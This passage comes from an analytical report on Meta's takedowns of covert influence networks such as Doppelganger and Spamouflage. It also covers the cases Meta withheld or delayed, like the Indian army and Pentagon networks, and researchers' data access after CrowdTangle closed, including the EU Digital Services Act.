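By the end of 2024, the operators had stopped trying to send Facebook users to the copied sites. Instead, they ran ads that Meta called "memes to nowhere", which had a few words over an image and no link. Meta attributes the change to its blocking of the sites' domains, which is plausible because the operators kept promoting the sites on other platforms.

In late January 2026, the activity on Meta's services suddenly stopped for more than a month. Meta gives no reason. The operators returned in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary. Ahead of the election there, they accused the Tisza party of shady deals with Brussels. Meta says it detected and removed this activity before the vote. In late May, they resumed targeting France and Germany but not Israel.

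Meanwhile, the organisations behind Doppelganger had started smaller campaigns that worked differently. SDA ran fake local news brands such as "Pulse Media UA", using the old redirects and geofencing, and gained about 1,300 Page followers in the one cluster that Meta described. ANO Dialog ran two other networks:

- One supported the "Strong Armenia" party and the billionaire Samvel Karapetyan before Armenia's June 2026 election. It included "Ani", the probable AI persona aimed at Armenians in Germany, whose profile promised honest opinions about Armenia. The network had about 9,600 followers on its Pages and 10,400 on Instagram.
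- The other targeted Moldova, the United States, Ukraine and several African countries. The operators ran surveys with leading questions, sometimes in the name of a fictitious research institute, then advertised the results as if they were real statistics. In the United States, they placed flattering articles about the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev on news sites that charge for publication, and surveyed Americans on whether they viewed Dmitriev positively.

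These campaigns are a better guide to the value of AI than the wine-glass images were. In 2024, the operators mainly used AI images to get disposable ads past a filter. The Ani persona needed a consistent face across photos and videos, and a persona like that can build a following over time. The audiences were still small, and Meta didn't say how many of the followers were real.

No outside audit has tested Meta's claims about Doppelganger's ads in 2025 or 2026 as the earlier studies did. A newer count suggests Meta still has trouble recognising political ads in general. Meta has since banned political ads in the EU, but EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports that the Romanian group Funky Citizens found 437 ads with political content on Romanian Facebook Pages, of which only 21 had a political label. The count wasn't about Doppelganger, and an ordinary local advertiser may be harder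 to spot than a network Meta has tracked for four years.

The copied news sites have also reappeared on X. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), from a company that investigates online threats, describes a wave of posts in October 2026 aimed at elections in the United States, Israel and France. More than 50 fake personas posted links that led through a chain of redirects to copies of *Le Parisien*, *Le Point* and the Israeli site Walla! News. Over 1,000 other accounts then spread the posts under popular conversations, in an estimated 150,000 or more quote-posts. The posts drew little authentic engagement, and by 10 October X had removed most of the quote-posts by suspending accounts. The operators had registered the three domains 17 months earlier and kept them in reserve. So Meta's blocking may well have worked on Facebook while doing little to stop the wider operation.

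### Spamouflage

Meta announced its main action against the Chinese operation Spamouflage in August 2023. In *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*, Rosen wrote that Meta had removed thousands of accounts and Pages, and called Spamouflage the largest known cross-platform covert influence operation in the world. It had targeted more than 50 apps, including YouTube, TikTok, X and dozens of small forums. "Largest" refers to how widely it spread, and Rosen gave no figure for how many real people it reached. The operation's early AI newsreaders and doctored audio don't seem to have attracted much of an audience.

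Security researchers already knew Spamouflage by name. Meta added the conclusion that activity across all these platforms belonged to one operation, and linked that operation to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". With this wording, Meta stops short of saying that a police agency ordered the work. Rosen's announcement doesn't include the evidence for the link, and Meta's account of it hasn't included any leak comparable to the SDA files.

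Meta has since removed other Chinese networks, including two that it hasn't identified as Spamouflage. One, which Meta reported in February 2025, posed as Tibetans living abroad and criticised the Dalai Lama, though some of its accounts posted in support of him. Its Pages had about 2,400 followers, and Meta connected it to a network it had reported in 2023. The other, in Meta's March 2026 report, targeted Taiwan with Pages such as "Taiwan Gossip Net", which invited people to submit anonymous complaints about public affairs. The network spent about $15,000 on ads and had its own Android app, and its Pages had about 93,000 followers. Each network focused on one community and adopted a local identity, whereas Spamouflage had spread its posts across dozens of platforms.

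## What Meta discloses, and what researchers can check without CrowdTangle

Outsiders can check few of the networks in the threat reports as closely as they can check Doppelganger. Meta finds each network, decides whether to report it, holds the evidence and assesses its own defenses. Readers therefore have to trust Meta's account of each network and its choice of which ones to report, though this doesn't make the reports false.

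### Where Meta has room to choose

In *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, François and douek (2021) explained that the public gets a description of a network if Meta classes it as CIB, but that the same accounts only add to a large total if Meta removes them as spam. The line between the two is blurred, so a platform can call a network spam to avoid attention or CIB to look vigilant. François and douek didn't show that Meta had done either, but they argued that nobody outside could tell, because the reports cover only what platforms "chose to investigate and disclose".

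For example, Google and Twitter had both disclosed removing Spamouflage accounts by 2021, but Facebook's CIB reports hadn't mentioned the operation. This may have been reasonable, since much of the material looked like ordinary spam. But two years later Meta called it the largest known operation of its kind, which readers could not have learned from the earlier reports.

The same problem affects Meta's newer figures. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under an EU code on disinformation, lists one CIB network affecting Europe in the second half of 2025. Meta also acted against about 1.8 billion fake accounts on Facebook worldwide in those six months, but gave no comparable description of who ran them. The one network was active in Poland and Belarus, so the count seems to leave out Doppelganger, which was still targeting France and Germany. Meta probably treats Doppelganger as an old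 network that keeps returning.

Colliver, King and Maharasingam-Shah (2020) found an earlier discrepancy when they reviewed two years of Facebook's reports in *Hoodwinked*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank. Facebook had said it removed over 50 networks in the year to October 2019, but they could find only 42 in its reports for roughly that period. Facebook may have counted related networks differently or left some out. The researchers called the CIB policy "somewhat cloaked in mystery" and warned that Facebook could be "finding what it looks for", so the many Russian and Iranian cases might partly reflect where its investigators were looking.

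### Networks that Meta left up or didn't announce

The best-documented case of withheld disclosure comes from India. Around late 2020, Facebook's investigators found hundreds of fake accounts that praised the Indian army's crackdown in Kashmir and accused Kashmiri journalists of sedition. Menn and Shih (2023) reported in *The Washington Post* that the army's Chinar Corps ran the network and that location data for some accounts led to an army building.

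Executives in Facebook's New Delhi office objected to removing the network, partly because they feared imprisonment for treason. The investigators gave their evidence to Twitter in the hope that it would act first, but Twitter did nothing at the time. The dispute delayed action for a year, until Nick Clegg ruled in the investigators' favour. Facebook removed the network on 28 January 2022.

The Indian executives then asked the company not to announce the removal. According to staff, Clegg and chief legal officer Jennifer Newstead agreed and had the policy changed so that Facebook would disclose takedowns unless doing so would endanger employees. The next quarterly report covered networks aimed at countries from Azerbaijan to Costa Rica but didn't mention the Indian one.

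Most of this comes from anonymous employees, but four people involved gave consistent accounts and Facebook didn't dispute them. There is also some public evidence. According to Kashmir Times' *How Army’s Chinar Corps Ran Fake Accounts in Kashmir*, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, noted that Facebook had suspended the corps' official accounts for CIB on the same day and restored them on 9 February. But The Wire's *Report Details How Army Used Fake Accounts to Target Kashmiri Journalists* notes that Stanford did not name an operator. The public learned that Facebook had traced the network to the army only because employees talked to reporters.

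Facebook's spokesperson, Margarita Franklin, said publicly, in general terms, that the company enforced its policies globally and also had to keep its employees safe. The safety concern was serious, since Indian police had gone to Twitter's offices in 2021. But Facebook could have said that it was withholding one network for safety reasons, without naming the country, so that readers would know the list was incomplete. If the exception still applies, Meta's 2026 aim of reporting "comprehensively" has a gap that nobody outside the company can measure.

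Political pressure can also affect which networks Meta investigates, and disclosure rules would not reveal a network that nobody had looked for. Brian Fishman, who led Facebook's work against extremist groups until 2021, told Menn and Shih that investigators who expected political trouble might spend their time on "Azerbaijan or somewhere else that won't be an issue".

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook fired in 2020, described a smaller case from late 2019, when she tried to remove about fifty accounts that benefited Vinod Sonkar, a member of parliament for India's ruling party, the BJP. The Caravan's *How Facebook delayed action on inauthentic accounts benefitting BJP MP Vinod Sonkar* reports Zhang's claim that Facebook approved the removal, then refused to carry it out after discovering that Sonkar's own account was part of the network. Facebook later said it had taken down many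 of the accounts but couldn't establish that Sonkar's page belonged to the network.

Those two accounts conflict, and the public evidence doesn't settle which is right. Zhang's comparison with other countries is still useful. Zhang told The Caravan that Facebook gave India more importance than Azerbaijan or Honduras, but that this also brought more political interference. On this account, Facebook may neglect small countries and protect politicians in large ones.

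The third case involves the government of Meta's home country, the United States. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) described a military operation that used fake accounts to turn people in the Philippines against Chinese vaccines, and that later expanded to Central Asia and the Middle East. According to three former US officials and another person, Facebook executives warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that their staff had easily identified the accounts. The military replied that many were for counterterrorism and asked Facebook to leave them up. It promised to stop the Covid propaganda, and some accounts stayed active.

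The campaign continued anyway, and Facebook complained again, this time to the Biden administration, soon after it took office in January 2021. Facebook usually removed such networks, but it negotiated with this operator. The Reuters article includes no response from Meta. In November 2022, after Stanford researchers had publicly flagged some of the same accounts, Meta published a network that it linked to people associated with the US military. The case therefore shows special treatment and a long delay, but not permanent concealment.

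### Does Meta spare Western countries and their allies?

Meta's disclosures cover more than operations from Russia, Iran and China. François and douek describe a network targeting Mali and the Central African Republic that Facebook linked to people associated with the French military. Facebook also disclosed American domestic networks that neither Google nor Twitter disclosed, including one tied to the political consultant Roger Stone.

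In August 2024, Meta reported another American network, built around a fictitious group called the Patriots Run Project. Its fake personas urged "real conservatives" in states such as Arizona and Pennsylvania to run for office as independents, and mixed politics with posts about local sports teams and restaurants. The network spent about $50,000 on ads. Meta linked it to people associated with a US-based entity called RT Group.

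The August 2026 report adds networks from Israel, from France and Spain, and from a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria. These are much weaker evidence of independence than the French military case or the March 2026 case that Meta linked to the Pakistani military's public relations wing. The Israeli network was for hire, and Meta judged that the freelancers behind the French and Spanish one were probably working for Russians, so naming either was unlikely to offend the government of the country it came from.

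Meta stayed silent about the Chinar Corps, though it has disclosed other Indian networks. The difference seems to be how much the company and its staff stood to lose. Facebook's employees in India feared prosecution, and it has more users there than the United States has people. Menn and Shih note that platforms lose little by exposing Russian or Chinese operations, because most platforms are banned in those countries or earn little there.

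### How much Meta relies on outsiders

Outside tips helped Facebook remove 29 (37%) of the 78 networks it took down between July 2018 and July 2020, according to Colliver and colleagues. Some cases may be counted twice because Facebook cited several sources for them. In the August 2024 report, outsiders, including the FBI and *Le Monde*, helped Meta with four of the six new networks. Six cases are too few to establish a trend, but outside help clearly still mattered after Meta's own teams had gained experience.

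The outsiders whose leads Meta followed had usually found only a small part of each network. The FBI's tip in 2024 covered a few of the accounts, and Meta traced the rest to two social media teams, in Sri Lanka and Nepal, working on a Russian operation. In late 2021, Meta began another investigation after reading public reports about a single fake account. Gleicher wrote in *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report* that the investigation led to a Chinese network of 595 Facebook and 86 Instagram accounts. Only Meta could have mapped those connections, but it may not have started looking without the outside leads.

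OpenAI, which alerted Meta to the Burke network described in the August 2026 report, can work from its own usage records. Journalists and academics usually start from public posts, so they need to be able to search Facebook and Instagram. Governments can also supply leads, but they have their own interests. According to François and douek, France was giving Facebook evidence about Russian propaganda in Africa while running its own covert campaign there.

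### What replaced CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle let academics and journalists follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram and download them in bulk. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024 and offers the Meta Content Library instead. The new tool covers more material, but fewer kinds of people can use it.

| | CrowdTangle | Meta Content Library, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Academics and journalists | Researchers at universities and non-profits that do research, after a review |
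| Commercial newsrooms | Yes | No |
| What it covers | Selected public Pages, groups and Instagram profiles | Posts on Pages, in groups and by many public profiles, plus Threads and WhatsApp Channels |
| Export | Bulk downloads | Posts by large or verified accounts only |

The library's coverage is an improvement. Meta told Congress in a letter that its new tools give access to more comprehensive data. According to the company, the library includes posts from Facebook profiles and personal Instagram accounts that are verified or have at least 100 followers, and the version for programmers also covers comments. Access is free, and researchers don't need Meta's approval to publish. The library also provides view counts, which the threat reports leave out, so a researcher who noticed a suspicious Page while it was still online could see how many views its posts were getting.

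The export rule is a bigger problem for this kind of research. Users can download posts from Facebook Pages with at least 15,000 followers, and from profiles that are verified or have at least 25,000. They have to analyse most other material in a secure online environment that Meta runs or approves. The Pages of the fake Burke think tank and the Moldovan network had far too few followers to qualify, so a researcher couldn't download their posts and compare them with the same operation's output on Telegram.

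Journalists lose the most from the change. Social Media Lab, a Canadian research group, noted that for-profit news organisations can't use the replacement tools. A commercial newspaper could still give Meta a lead, as *Le Monde* did in 2024, but its reporters would have to find it without the library or work with an approved researcher.

Approval can also take longer than a short campaign. In July 2025, Bellingcat's *Meta Content Library* guide put the usual review at two to four weeks and the longest at three to six months. The University of Michigan handled applications then. In December 2025, Meta moved application reviews to CASD, a French data centre, so those times may no longer apply.

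There is little evidence on how well the library works in practice. In a survey reported in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown*, 32 of 36 respondents feared that losing CrowdTangle would hinder their work. One academic institution expected to stop using Facebook data altogether. But the sample was small, and the survey recorded respondents' fears rather than what later happened to their projects.

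*The Data Transparency Crisis*, a more recent assessment by NetLab UFRJ, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, calls the library "poorly performing" and the approval process "arbitrary". Meta says that CASD reviews applications independently. Both could be partly right, since even an independent reviewer applies the eligibility rules that Meta wrote, and those rules exclude commercial newsrooms regardless of the quality of their proposals.

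### What happens to the evidence after a removal

In its description of the library, Meta doesn't say whether a network's posts stay there after the company removes the network. Most readers learn of a network only when Meta announces its removal. If the posts are gone by then, readers can't check what the network posted on Facebook unless somebody saved it, though the threat indicators may still lead them to its websites.

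Meta once partly addressed this with an archive of posts from removed networks, which it began testing in late 2020. By December 2021, it had shared data on about 100 takedowns with a small group of researchers, who could search and compare operations and see the posts much as they had originally looked. Gleicher named five teams that had given feedback, including Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory. He promised to admit more researchers in the following months, and Meta later invited applications by email.

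It is unclear whether the archive is still available. It used CrowdTangle's interface, which Meta has since closed, and Meta's April 2026 description of the Content Library doesn't mention the archive. If it is gone, researchers have lost the best way to check what Meta wrote about a network's posts, including how much of the material looked AI-generated.

The Kashmir case shows how useful such data can be. Twitter gave researchers the posts from its half of the network, and the *Post* used them to find 28 accounts sharing the same criticism of Pakistan within 32 minutes. Facebook said it hadn't preserved the posts from its half.

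Meta defends its restrictions mainly on privacy grounds. That is reasonable for a search tool that covers ordinary people's posts, and for networks that used real people's accounts, such as the one run by freelancers in Africa. It is a weaker argument for withholding posts from fake accounts. François and douek observed that platforms could be unusually open about the first Russian cases because the accounts were fake.

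### What European law may change

The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires the largest online platforms to give researchers access to public data. The European Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024, partly over the closure of CrowdTangle. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta had made access too difficult for researchers. Meta denied breaking the law.

New data access rules also took effect that month, letting researchers approved by national regulators request non-public data from the largest platforms to study risks to the EU. In principle, a researcher could ask how many Europeans had seen a removed network's posts, or how many Doppelganger ads Meta had blocked. The answers would be more useful than any wider search of public posts, because researchers could use them to test Meta's claims about its enforcement.

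But regulators need enough staff to enforce this right, and in November 2026 EU DisinfoLab described the Commission's enforcement of the law as understaffed. The right also does little for people outside the EU. NetLab UFRJ's *Results* rates the transparency tools of Meta and several other companies as "Limited" or "Meaningful" in the EU, but "Deficient" or worse in Brazil. Many of the networks in Meta's reports target Africa, Asia and Latin America, and researchers there can't use the European rules to study what those networks did in their own countries.
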